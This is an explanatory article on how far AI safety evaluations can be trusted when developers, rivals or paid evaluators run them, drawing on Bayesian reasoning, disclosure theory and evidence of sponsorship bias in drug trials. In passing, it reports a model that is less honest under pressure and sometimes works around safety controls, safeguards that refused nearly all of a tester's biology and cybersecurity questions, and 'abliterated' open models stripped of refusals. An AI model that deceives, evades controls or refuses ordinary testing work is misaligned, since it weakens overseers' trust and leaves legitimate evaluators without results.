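# Credibility of Safety Evaluations Produced by Competing AI Developers

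## Who tests AI models and why the source matters

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before and after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this and publish results. Customers, regulators and courts then have to decide how much to trust results from a company that benefits when they are favourable. Medicine and accounting have long had versions of this problem. In AI, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, developers largely control the choice of tests and testers, the funding, the release of results and even their interpretation.

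### Safety evaluations, benchmarks and system cards

A safety evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something harmful, or tends to do it. Ability and tendency need different tests. To measure ability, the tester tries to get the model to do its worst. Irregular, an outside firm that has tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, typically instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack and tells it that it is working in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that often has no internet connection. Irregular then scores how well the model hacks its target, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

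Testers measure tendency by watching how the model handles requests it should refuse or treat with care. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari gives an example from Anthropic's research. A user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and over several messages the request turns out to be a romance scam. Anthropic fails the model if it answers inappropriately at any point in such a conversation, whereas a tester who graded only the first answer might well pass the same model.

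A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many models in the same form to compare their scores. GPQA Diamond, a well-known benchmark of graduate-level science questions, measures knowledge rather than harm, but it shows how much a score can depend on the scorer. When the testing company Vals AI ran it on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic's safety filters blocked many of the questions. Vals AI got 93.18% when it let a weaker Claude model answer the blocked questions, and 55.56% when it counted them as failures. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports both scores, which put the model in second place and 94th place respectively.

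Red-teaming is improvised testing in which people or automated systems play the attacker and adapt their methods to the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a red team's failure to find faults does not show that the risk is low, because teams with little access or few resources often miss them. The results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. A tester who would prefer to find nothing can get that result by making little effort.

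A system card is a developer's report on a new model's properties and risks, usually including test results. The format grew out of the "model card", which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, before today's general-purpose models existed. *EvalCards* (2025) criticises that template for lacking a dedicated place for safety evaluations. Developers now give these evaluations plenty of space. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. For rivals' models, it generally used figures from the rivals' own publications or public leaderboards, though it ran some of those tests too. The card includes some unfavourable findings. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and it raised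 its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

### What each kind of tester stands to gain

Everyone who tests AI models has some conflict of interest. The US Institute of Medicine's 2009 definition, quoted on Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* page, describes a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. In medicine, the primary interests include patients' welfare and the integrity of research, while the secondary ones include money, career advancement, recognition and favours to friends. For a safety evaluation, the primary interest is an accurate finding about the model. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *conflict of interest* entry makes clear that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually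 sways anyone. Identifying a tester's conflict therefore establishes a risk of error but doesn't show that the evaluation is wrong.

A developer that tests its own model benefits if the model looks safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest because the same company pursues capability, speed and market share while deciding when its own product is too risky to release. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. But a developer also needs accurate results, because in-house testing is how it finds weaknesses in time to fix them. Its interest in looking safe probably affects what it publishes more than how it runs tests internally, and outsiders usually see only what it publishes.

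A developer gains if a competitor's model looks unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and developers also test competitors' models, with less publicity, whenever they run them to fill in a comparison table. But their motives are mixed, because portraying a competitor's model as dangerous may frighten their own customers as well. Brundage and colleagues recall the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, after which distrust spread from the guilty companies to others and lasted for years.

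Outside evaluators build no competing models, and the best-known ones are small nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research. If the developer pays, the evaluator has an incentive to be agreeable so that it wins the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that staff may hold shares in a company they assess, or hope to work there later. They cite as a warning the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. AI already has similar arrangements. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, so Accenture staff will work inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Accenture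 also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools.

Refusing fees from developers reduces an evaluator's conflict of interest but does not remove it. NPR reports that METR takes no other payment from developers but has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Evaluators can also be biased toward finding danger, since some people enter the field because they fear what AI may do, and a group whose purpose is to warn of a danger has reasons to find one.

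Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are also outside evaluators, but they answer to governments that may want their national industries to do well. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes President Trump as unwilling to impede the growth of an industry that is driving the US economy. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the international network of such institutes gives building trust and supporting "confident adoption" as reasons for its work. These sources are thin evidence of favouritism because they show only a motive, and Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the British and American institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. National favouritism, if it exists, would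 probably appear as leniency towards domestic developers and severity towards foreign ones.

### Why outsiders cannot simply check

The source of a safety evaluation matters largely because outsiders cannot repeat the test on most frontier models. These models are closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on its own machines. Outsiders send prompts through an interface and read the responses. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only this "black-box" access at the end of 2025, and such access can come with further restrictions. Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, which cover two of the subjects that matter most to safety testers. Anthropic had not publicly released the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, so independent testers could not evaluate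 it.

Testers are also short of time and money. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Large tests now use so much computing power that they are becoming prohibitively expensive to build, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and testers often share a single connection with a cap on its use. Governments face similar limits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the three joint testing exercises that the international network has published. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and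 translated test data for the 2025 exercise, but the review found no record that it ran a model.

Developers withhold some details of their biological and chemical weapons testing because publication could help an attacker. Evaluators also keep their test questions secret, since a test loses its value once a developer can train a model on them, but anyone who tests through a developer's interface gives that developer the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

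A technical solution may be possible. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept its weights hidden from AVERI. The evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process. Policy keeps other tests from public view. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* criticizes the White House for showing its framework for testing new models only to the companies taking part. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers and evaluators were still arguing in October 2026 over what evaluators may publish.

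### Discounting the source

A reader who cannot repeat a test has to judge it partly by who ran it. Giving a finding less weight because of who produced it or paid for it is called source discounting. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) discounts developers' self-tests of how models handle sensitive content on this basis alone. It calls the tests "often methodologically sophisticated and commendably transparent" and names no flaw in any particular one, but holds that developers cannot credibly evaluate their own products because the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity. The paper also offers its own method as the way to fill the gap, so its authors have an interest in the conclusion. The same is true of *Frontier AI Auditing*, many of whose authors work for organisations that assess AI models. A reader who discounts findings by source therefore has to give these papers'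 arguments less weight too.

If a reader trusts a result biased by the tester's interests, a dangerous model may go into use as safe. A reader can also make the mistake of rejecting a sound result because of its source. This second mistake gets less attention, but it matters in this field because the developer often holds the only evidence. When Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found that the model worked around safety controls in rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An outsider sending prompts through an interface could not see those records. A reader who ignored all self-tests would miss this unfavorable finding as well as developers' favorable claims about their own models.

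Whether readers are in fact making either mistake is hard to say, partly because arguments about developers' tests tend to run three questions together:

- Do interested testers produce different results from disinterested ones?
- Do audiences mark results down because of who produced them?
- Do audiences mark them down by the right amount?

A hypothetical example shows how the two questions differ. Suppose developers report that their models refuse 98% of harmful requests, and disinterested testers using the same method find 94%. The answer to the first question is then yes, by four percentage points. For the second question, suppose members of the public are asked what they think the true figure is when a developer reports 98%. Those who say 98% are too trusting, because they don't discount the claim at all. Those who say 94% are about right. Those who say 70% discount the claim so heavily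 that they are further from the truth than people who accept the developer's figure.

Evidence that tests are biased does not show that the public trusts them too much, nor does public suspicion show that they are biased. Answering the third question requires measuring, for the same kind of test, both the gap between self-test and outside results and how much the public discounts self-test results. Differences in scoring rules, rather than the testers' interests, may explain such a gap. Vals AI's two scores for Claude Fable 5 differ by almost 38 points even though the tester was the same.

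## What a rational reader should infer from an interested source

How much to discount a finding depends on how often the same tester would have reported it if it were false. A developer that declares its model safe after every test gives readers no new information by doing so again. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, expresses this idea mathematically.

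### The odds calculation

Take a model that has a 20% chance of containing some dangerous flaw before anyone tests it. Written as odds, that is 1 to 4. Under Bayes' rule, a reader who receives a report multiplies the odds by the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the flaw exists than if it does not:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance of the report if there is a flaw ÷ chance of the report if there is none)

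Suppose there is a 20% chance of a flaw, or odds of 1 to 4, before testing. A neutral tester reports a flaw 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. A report of a flaw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 10, or 8, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A clean report has a ratio of 20 ÷ 90, which lowers the probability to 5%.

Suppose the tester is a rival inclined to find fault. It reports a flaw 90% of the time when there is one, but also 40% of the time when there isn't. The rival catches more real flaws than the neutral tester, but it raises so many false alarms that the ratio falls to 2.25, and its report of a flaw raises the probability of one to only 36%. Its clean report lowers that probability to 4%, slightly below the neutral tester's 5%.

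A developer testing its own model has the opposite bias from a competitor testing it. Suppose a developer inclined to find nothing reports a flaw 50% of the time when there is one and 2% of the time when there isn't. If the probability of a flaw was 20% before the test, a clean report is weak evidence and lowers it only to 11%, but an admitted flaw raises it to 86%.

| Tester | Reports a flaw when there is one | Reports a flaw when there is none | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
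|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Rival inclined to find fault | 90% | 40% | 36% | 4% |
| Developer testing its own model | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

These percentages are hypothetical. A reader would have to estimate the real ones from a tester's record, or from a field such as drug trials where researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship.

Readers who disagree about a model can still agree on how strong the evidence is. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves that one report is better news than another for every reader, whatever their prior beliefs, exactly when the likelihood ratios rank the reports that way. If a neutral tester's alarm is 8 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, a reader who began with a 5% probability that the model is unsafe and a reader who began with 50% should both multiply their odds by 8. They give the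 alarm the same weight, though they end at 30% and 89%.

The example also shows how both kinds of mistaken reader go wrong. The rival raises an alarm half the time. A reader who allows for its bias puts the probability of a flaw at 36% after an alarm and 4% after a clean report, which averages out to the correct 20%. A reader who takes the rival for a neutral tester puts it at 67% or 5%, and the average of those estimates is nearly twice the true rate. A reader who ignores the rival stays at 20% even after a clean report, which should lower the estimate to 4%.

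### Findings against interest

A finding against interest is a result that hurts the party reporting it, such as a developer's clean report on a rival's model or its admission of a problem in its own. The arithmetic only partly supports the extra weight people often give such findings, because the weight they deserve depends on how the tester's bias works.

Suppose the rival runs the neutral test but reports a flaw after one in three clean results. Its false-alarm rate is again 40%. Its clean reports become a third rarer whether or not the flaw exists, so their likelihood ratio does not change. After a clean report, the reader still puts the chance of a flaw at 5%, just as with the neutral tester. To bring that down to 4%, the rival has to search harder and catch flaws that the neutral tester misses. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, it must catch more than 87% of real flaws for its clean report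 to be more reassuring than the neutral tester's.

The same goes for admissions. If a developer runs the neutral test and withholds three in eight of its alarms, regardless of whether they are true, each alarm it publishes is still as likely to be true as a neutral tester's, 67%. The 86% in the table assumes that the developer also rechecks its alarms and discards false ones, which is a fair assumption about a company with a product to protect. For instance, Anthropic's report that its Mythos 5.1 model is less honest under pressure than its other recent models is unlikely to be the result of carelessness, because the finding is inconvenient for the company.

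These inferences depend on knowing the tester's interest. A rival may prefer to be lenient, perhaps because it expects the other company to test its models next. Its reports then resemble a self-test, and a clean one leaves an 11% chance of a flaw, though a reader who assumes the rival is hostile will put the chance at 4%. A reader who thinks the two motives equally likely should put it at about 9%, which is higher than after a neutral tester's clean report. A reader therefore needs some evidence that a rival had an interest in reporting flaws before treating its clean report as a statement against its interest.

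### Selective reporting

Testers usually run many tests, and a tester who chooses which results to publish can mislead readers without misstating any result.

Suppose a rival runs ten independent tests on a model, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the model has no flaw, the chance that all ten come out clean is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the rival has at least one alarm to publish about 65% of the time. If the model does have the flaw, and each test catches it 80% of the time, at least one alarm is almost certain. The likelihood ratio of "at least one alarm" is therefore only about 1.5, and a reader who initially thought a flaw was 20% likely should raise that estimate to 28% after seeing a published alarm. A reader who believes that the rival ran a single neutral test will raise it to 67%.

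If the rival had published all ten results and nine were clean, the reader should have concluded that the model almost certainly lacked the flaw, because about eight of the tests would have detected it if it were there. Real tests are less independent than these because similar prompts tend to produce similar mistakes, so both conclusions would be weaker in practice.

A developer can also run many tests on its own model and publish only a clean result. Even if the model has the flaw, ten tests that each miss it 20% of the time will give at least one clean result 89% of the time. Publishing that result should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the model has the flaw only from 20% to 18%. Pre-registration, in which a tester publicly states a test's design and outcome measures before running it, helps mainly because it lets the reader know how many tests there were.

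Experiments suggest that how evidence is selected deserves close attention. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had senders try to influence a receiver by disclosing checkable evidence that they picked from a larger pool. This selection often distorted communication more than outright concealment did. Some senders were averse to deceiving and disclosed more than theory predicts, so it is somewhat too pessimistic to assume that every tester exploits every opportunity to mislead.

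Selection can also happen before there are any results. In *Persuasion bias in science*, Di Tillio and Ottaviani model a researcher who wants an evaluator to accept a treatment and can rig a randomised trial in three ways: choosing subjects who will respond well, assigning subjects to the treatment based on how they were doing beforehand, or reporting only some outcomes. When acceptance is costly enough, the evaluator loses from hand-picked subjects and hand-picked outcomes but gains from rigged assignment. The closest equivalents in AI testing are of the two harmful kinds: choosing prompts that the developer knows its model handles well, and publishing only the good scores. A laboratory study of the hand-picked-subjects game, also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, found that researchers behaved much as the theory predicts but evaluators did not, and that researchers always benefited from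 being able to manipulate.

### What silence reveals

A sceptical reader can respond to selective reporting by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. Under the right conditions, this forces developers to disclose everything, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose four developers score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test, and customers can verify any score that is published. If all four keep quiet, customers assume each scored the average, 60. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing. Customers now know that a silent developer has either 50 or 30, and they assume 40, so the developer with 50 publishes too. Customers can then infer that the last silent developer scored 30, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

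Milgrom proves a general version of this for a salesman who can be vague or withhold data but cannot lie, and a buyer who takes the salesman's motives into account. The salesman can always show everything, so whatever he does instead must work out at least as well for him in every case. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so withholding cannot beat full disclosure on average. It therefore cannot beat full disclosure in any single case either, and the salesman ends up conveying everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

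The weak point in Milgrom's argument is his explicit assumption that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Readers of AI safety evaluations can seldom tell whether a developer is doing so. They don't know how many tests it ran, and they often cannot check the results it published.

Suppose that half of all developers run the neutral test for some hazard and publish only clean results, so that silence is 90% likely if the flaw exists and 55% likely if it doesn't. A reader who sees no result can't tell whether the developer found a flaw or never looked, and should raise the probability of a flaw only from 20% to 29%. If the reader knew that the developer had run the test, the probability would rise to 67%. A developer with a bad result therefore does much better by staying quiet, and readers' suspicion of silence no longer pushes developers to disclose. Requiring developers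 to disclose which tests they ran, but not the results, would restore that pressure.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many results. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each hidden result is no better than the worst one shown. This is a sensible way to read a summary table in a system card, but again the reader has to know there are hidden results.

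Later theory somewhat relaxes the demand for proof. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Endogenous Information* (Escudé, 2019) studies an expert who can secretly gather any information but can prove only part of it. In every equilibrium where the expert has any influence, the expert reveals everything. That is encouraging for AI, where developers can document some claims and not others. But the model assumes that gathering information is free, and large safety evaluations are expensive. The result also doesn't rule out equilibria where the expert has no influence, as would be the case for a developer whose claims nobody believes.

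### Whether competition brings out the truth

If readers cannot force a developer to disclose information, its competitors might. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study this possibility assuming that the parties' information is verifiable, and find that the outcome depends largely on the reader. A reader who thinks strategically, knows the subject and knows what each party wants may not need competition, because unravelling leads even a single party to disclose. For a naive or poorly informed reader, competition is generally not enough.

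The public needs less knowledge and less strategic sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because any mistaken belief then harms somebody who can correct it. If the public underestimates a model's danger, a rival gains by producing evidence of the danger, and if the public overestimates it, the developer gains by producing evidence of safety. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes a naive reader as one who learns only what somebody discloses. Adding a party with a conflicting interest raises the chance that such a reader receives the evidence.

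The argument works only if the rival has the evidence, a condition that fits AI badly. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in persuasion* shows how much this condition matters with an example of two drug companies. Each company's drug has a one-in-five chance of suiting any patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to suit them. Each company can either run a test that reveals which patients its own drug suits or run no test.

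If neither company tests its drug, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one tests, it sells only to the 20% whom its drug suits. Its competitor sells to 40%, because patients who always buy something choose the untested drug when they learn that the tested one won't suit them. If both test, each sells to 34%. So each company does better by not testing, whatever the other does, even though both would gain if both tested. A single company that owned both drugs would test them, so competition in this market leaves patients knowing less.

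Gentzkow and Kamenica then identify the condition that rules this out. Each party must be able, on its own, to add any evidence the parties could produce together, which they call being "Blackwell-connected". When this holds, and the parties don't randomise their choice of tests, competition never leaves readers with less information than collusion would. If the parties would reveal more by colluding, at least one of them must prefer that more be revealed, and it could have added the missing evidence by itself while competing. Two drug companies meet the condition if each can commission trials of both drugs, but not if each can test only its own.

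AI developers fall between these two cases. Any of them can prompt a competitor's public model and count how often it refuses harmful requests, so the condition nearly holds for questions of that kind. But a rival can't inspect the competitor's weights, its unreleased models, or its records of how the model behaves inside the company. Safety filters may also block the rival's questions, as they did when Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5. For hazards that show up only with deeper access, competition isn't guaranteed in theory to reveal more, and may reveal less. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that everyone sees the outcome of every test and that no party knows anything in advance. A developer violates both assumptions if it tries out a test privately before deciding whether to run it officially.

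*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosing verifiable information takes resources, each party may disclose less because it expects others to disclose more, and adding a party can leave the reader worse off. If hiding or falsifying information takes resources instead, each party is more open when it expects the others to be open. Publishing an AI safety evaluation takes staff time and can use up secret test questions, so the first result may apply to AI developers.

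Laboratory evidence is more favourable to competition. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared a single sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. Together, the two senders revealed more than the single sender, and the first of them relied less on noisy signals than the single sender did. AI developers follow the same sequence when one publishes a test of its own model and a rival then publishes a test of that model, but unlike the senders in the experiment, they do not have equal access to what is being tested.

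### Paying testers to take sides

Another argument for partisan testers is that finding a flaw in a model is hard work, and someone has to want to do it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a decision maker may do better with two partisans than with one neutral investigator. Beniers and colleagues set out its economic model step by step.

A hypothetical regulator can tighten the rules for a model, loosen them or leave them alone, and it wants evidence on both sides. It can't observe how hard an investigator works or write the quality of evidence into a contract, so it has to base the investigator's pay on the resulting decision. In this example, a search for evidence on either side costs $12,000 and succeeds 40% of the time.

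First suppose the regulator hires one investigator and promises a bonus if the rules change in either direction. Searching one side gives the investigator a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching the other side as well raises this only to 48%, because evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the rules as they are. The second search costs $12,000, so the bonus must be at least $150,000 for the extra eight points to cover it. With that bonus, the regulator expects to pay $72,000 for searches that cost $24,000. If a search succeeded more than half the time, the second one would reduce the chance of a bonus, and no bonus of this kind would give the investigator a reason to do it.

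If the regulator hires one advocate for tightening and one for loosening, and each wins only when it finds evidence and its opponent does not, each has a 24% chance of winning. A $50,000 bonus for winning is enough to get each advocate to do the work. The regulator should expect to pay $24,000 in total, which is exactly what the work costs.

This is a good argument for paying somebody to attack a developer's safety claims, but a weaker one for relying on rivals to do it. The advocates in the model are motivated only by the regulator's payments, while AI developers have commercial interests that no regulator chose. The model also assumes equal access, but a developer's critics usually have much less access than the developer. Finally, the advocates have nothing to conceal because they look only for evidence they want to present. A developer, however, tests its AI model partly to fix it, so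 it regularly finds evidence against itself.

Beniers and colleagues add that it is often better to have the advocates work in turn. When both search at once over a long period and one finds something early, the other expects to lose its bonus and gives up unless the regulator also pays for leaving things unchanged, which rewards idleness. If one side presents its case first, the regulator can set the other's reward based on that case, but the decision is slower or the search less thorough. For AI, the natural sequence would be a developer's self-test followed by a paid challenge, but the challenger would need more than the four days that OpenAI gave SecureBio with its Astra model.

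### When rivals want the same thing

Each of these arguments for competition weakens if the competitors' interests turn out not to be opposed. That can happen without any secret agreement.

Companies that expect to compete for years have reason to be cautious about revealing evidence. *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion* (Whitmeyer, 2018) models two sellers who decide in every period how much to reveal about their own products, with all past results remaining public. Au and Kawai had shown that in a single round, each seller reveals more when there are more sellers. Whitmeyer finds that sellers with longer horizons reveal less, because a bad result loses them future customers as well as today's.

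In the extreme case, the seller with the better reputation reveals nothing. Suppose buyers think the leader's product is 80% likely to be good and the trailing seller's is 60% likely. The trailing seller chooses a test that has a 75% chance of bringing it level with the leader and a 25% chance of proving its product bad. The model is harsher than the AI market in one way, since its buyers always buy from one of the two sellers, so neither has to persuade them to buy at all. It also covers only tests of a seller's own product. But concern for the long term could also restrain tests of rivals' products, because a developer that publishes a damaging report on a competitor can expect one in return.

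Rivals can also agree sincerely and forcefully when a third party threatens them both. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* recounts a July 2026 Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic had united in warning US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models are cheaper to run, and Mozilla estimated in September that they were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of calls to slow frontier development "very suspicious", though Loke also thinks the companies' safety worries are real. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

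Such agreement may add little, as the odds calculation shows. A reader who treats two warnings as independent reports from neutral testers multiplies the odds by 8 twice and goes from 20% to 94%. A reader who allows for both companies being rivals inclined to find fault, but still treats their warnings as independent, reaches 56%. If both companies are relying on the same evidence and responding to the same commercial pressure, the second warning adds nothing to the first, and the reader should stop at 36%. OpenAI and Anthropic would not profit by contradicting each other about cheap open-weight competitors, so their agreement on that subject is weaker evidence than agreement on subjects where they would.

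A shared motive doesn't make the warning false. Tom's Hardware also reports that people distribute "abliterated" versions of open-weight models, altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. No developer can recall a model once others have copied it. The Chinese developers and the businesses that use their models have an interest in answering the warning. Repeating the test is better than guessing at motives, and anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and do so.

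## Do sponsored tests give different results? Evidence from drug trials

Drug companies often run trials comparing their own product with a competitor's. The competitor, a university or a government agency may also run a trial of the same two drugs. The drugs are the same in every trial, so if each company's product keeps doing better in that company's own trials, the likely cause is something the companies do. AI developers test their own and each other's models in a similar way, but medicine has decades of results to compare.

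### The same two drugs with different funders

Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and, over the next decade and a half, funded trials comparing it with Prozac, Eli Lilly's bestseller. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, so *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) makes the same kind of comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, the drugs used for schizophrenia. All the trials were randomised and double-blind, so neither the patients nor their assessors knew who was getting which drug. Oostrom counts a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer funded the trial, supplied the data through its website, or had a declared link to one of the trial's authors.

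The drug paroxetine shows how the method works. In sponsored trials, 47% of patients responded to paroxetine (their depression score fell by at least half) and 31% responded to a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In unsponsored trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to the placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points. Comparing 47% with 25% would have exaggerated the effect, because patients in the sponsored trials did better even on the placebo.

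Oostrom compares trials only with other trials of the same pair of drugs. Companies tend to fund trials of more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competitors, so a study that compared all industry trials with all others could not separate the effect of those choices from any bias in the trials themselves.

In the February 2024 draft of the paper, the average treatment beat the placebo by 0.35 standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary between groups of patients. In trials without a placebo, the comparison was with the weakest drug. Sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations, about half of that advantage, with a margin of error of roughly 0.10. It also raised a drug's chance of being the most effective treatment in its trial by 28 percentage points, where the average chance was 39%. The abstract of the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* published later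 that year states Oostrom's conclusion without figures.

Timing could explain part of the gap. Companies run most of the early trials, and a drug that wins approval partly through lucky results tends to look worse later, whoever tests it. When Oostrom looks only at trials published after approval, the effect falls to 0.145, and adjusting for the number of years since approval brings it to 0.135. Giving large trials more weight brings it to 0.10. The effect remains in all of these checks, though "about half" is near the top of the range of estimates.

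The estimate is larger for pairs of drugs that only industry has tested (0.25) than for pairs that also have unsponsored trials (0.16). This makes sense if both companies bias their trials. The difference between Wyeth's trials and neutral ones reflects only Wyeth's bias, while the difference between Wyeth's trials and Eli Lilly's reflects both companies' biases, since each favors its own drug. However, both estimates are imprecise, and the difference could be due to chance.

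### Companies that win their own trials

Competing companies' trials can produce contradictory conclusions. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres and colleagues collected trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. They masked the drugs' names and doses in 30 abstracts of company-funded trials and had two physicians, who did not know the sponsors, judge which drug each abstract favoured. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30, and for some pairs of drugs, trials with different sponsors favoured different drugs.

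If 90% is the true rate, readers learn very little from a company's win. A reader might start out thinking that either of two drugs is equally likely to be the better one. Even if the company's drug always wins when it is better, a win should raise the reader's estimate that it is better only from 50% to 56%, because 50 ÷ 90 is about 0.56. A loss would be far more informative, because under the same assumption it would show that the company's drug was not the better one.

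Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, found a similar pattern in 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. In each trial they called one drug the test drug, usually the newer statin. Among the 95 trials that declared industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times as high when its maker paid for the trial. For example, if 20% of other companies' trials favoured the test drug, odds 20 times as high would mean that 83% of its maker's trials did. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 93. Bero and colleagues adjusted for features such as blinding and sample size but did not match trials that compared the same two drugs, so some of the effect may come from companies choosing comparisons they expected their drug to win.

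Bero and colleagues found no significant difference in results when they compared all industry-funded trials with the rest. The industry group included trials funded by the test drug's maker and trials funded by its competitors, so opposite biases may have cancelled out. Readers therefore need to know which company paid for a trial and which drug it sells, not just that the money came from industry.

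### How the tilt gets in

Heres and colleagues looked for explanations in the full reports and identified dose as one. Evidence from the mid-1990s indicated that the best dose of risperidone was 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials, but competitors consistently used more, and several trials allowed up to 12 mg. Trials involving olanzapine often capped it at 15 mg, although Heres and colleagues considered 20 mg the most effective dose.

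The choice of patients could also favour one side. Doctors had been prescribing risperidone for more than five years when trials compared some of the newer drugs with it, and reports seldom stated whether the trial had excluded patients whom risperidone had already failed to help. Some reports also described in detail the results that favoured the sponsor, but put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end or left them out.

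Heres and colleagues stress that they could not prove that any of these choices changed a result, and that most of the problems were subtle. They also found that industry trials were often larger and better run than independent ones. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers by Lundh and colleagues, likewise found that industry-sponsored studies did no worse than others on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding. But they were 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. A biased study may therefore pass a standard quality checklist.

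Missing trials would help explain this, since reviewers can apply a checklist only to studies they can see. Oostrom finds little sign that trial design explains the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drugs. Trials of the same pair of drugs had similar lengths, doses and numbers of patients whoever paid for them. Adjusting for such features barely changed the result, though the data omit some things a sponsor might vary, such as how closely doctors monitored patients. But the better a sponsored drug did, the more likely its trial was to be published, while for unsponsored drugs the link was weak.

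Oostrom tests how much the unpublished trials matter by adding them back in. Including each of the 77 for which data exist once reduces the sponsorship effect by 20%, but many more are missing. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23%, or about one in four, had results in Oostrom's data. Counting each known unpublished trial four times halves the effect. Adding enough copies of them to make the whole sample four times as large cuts it by about 90%. This last figure assumes that the trials nobody has seen resemble the known unpublished ones, and Oostrom calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

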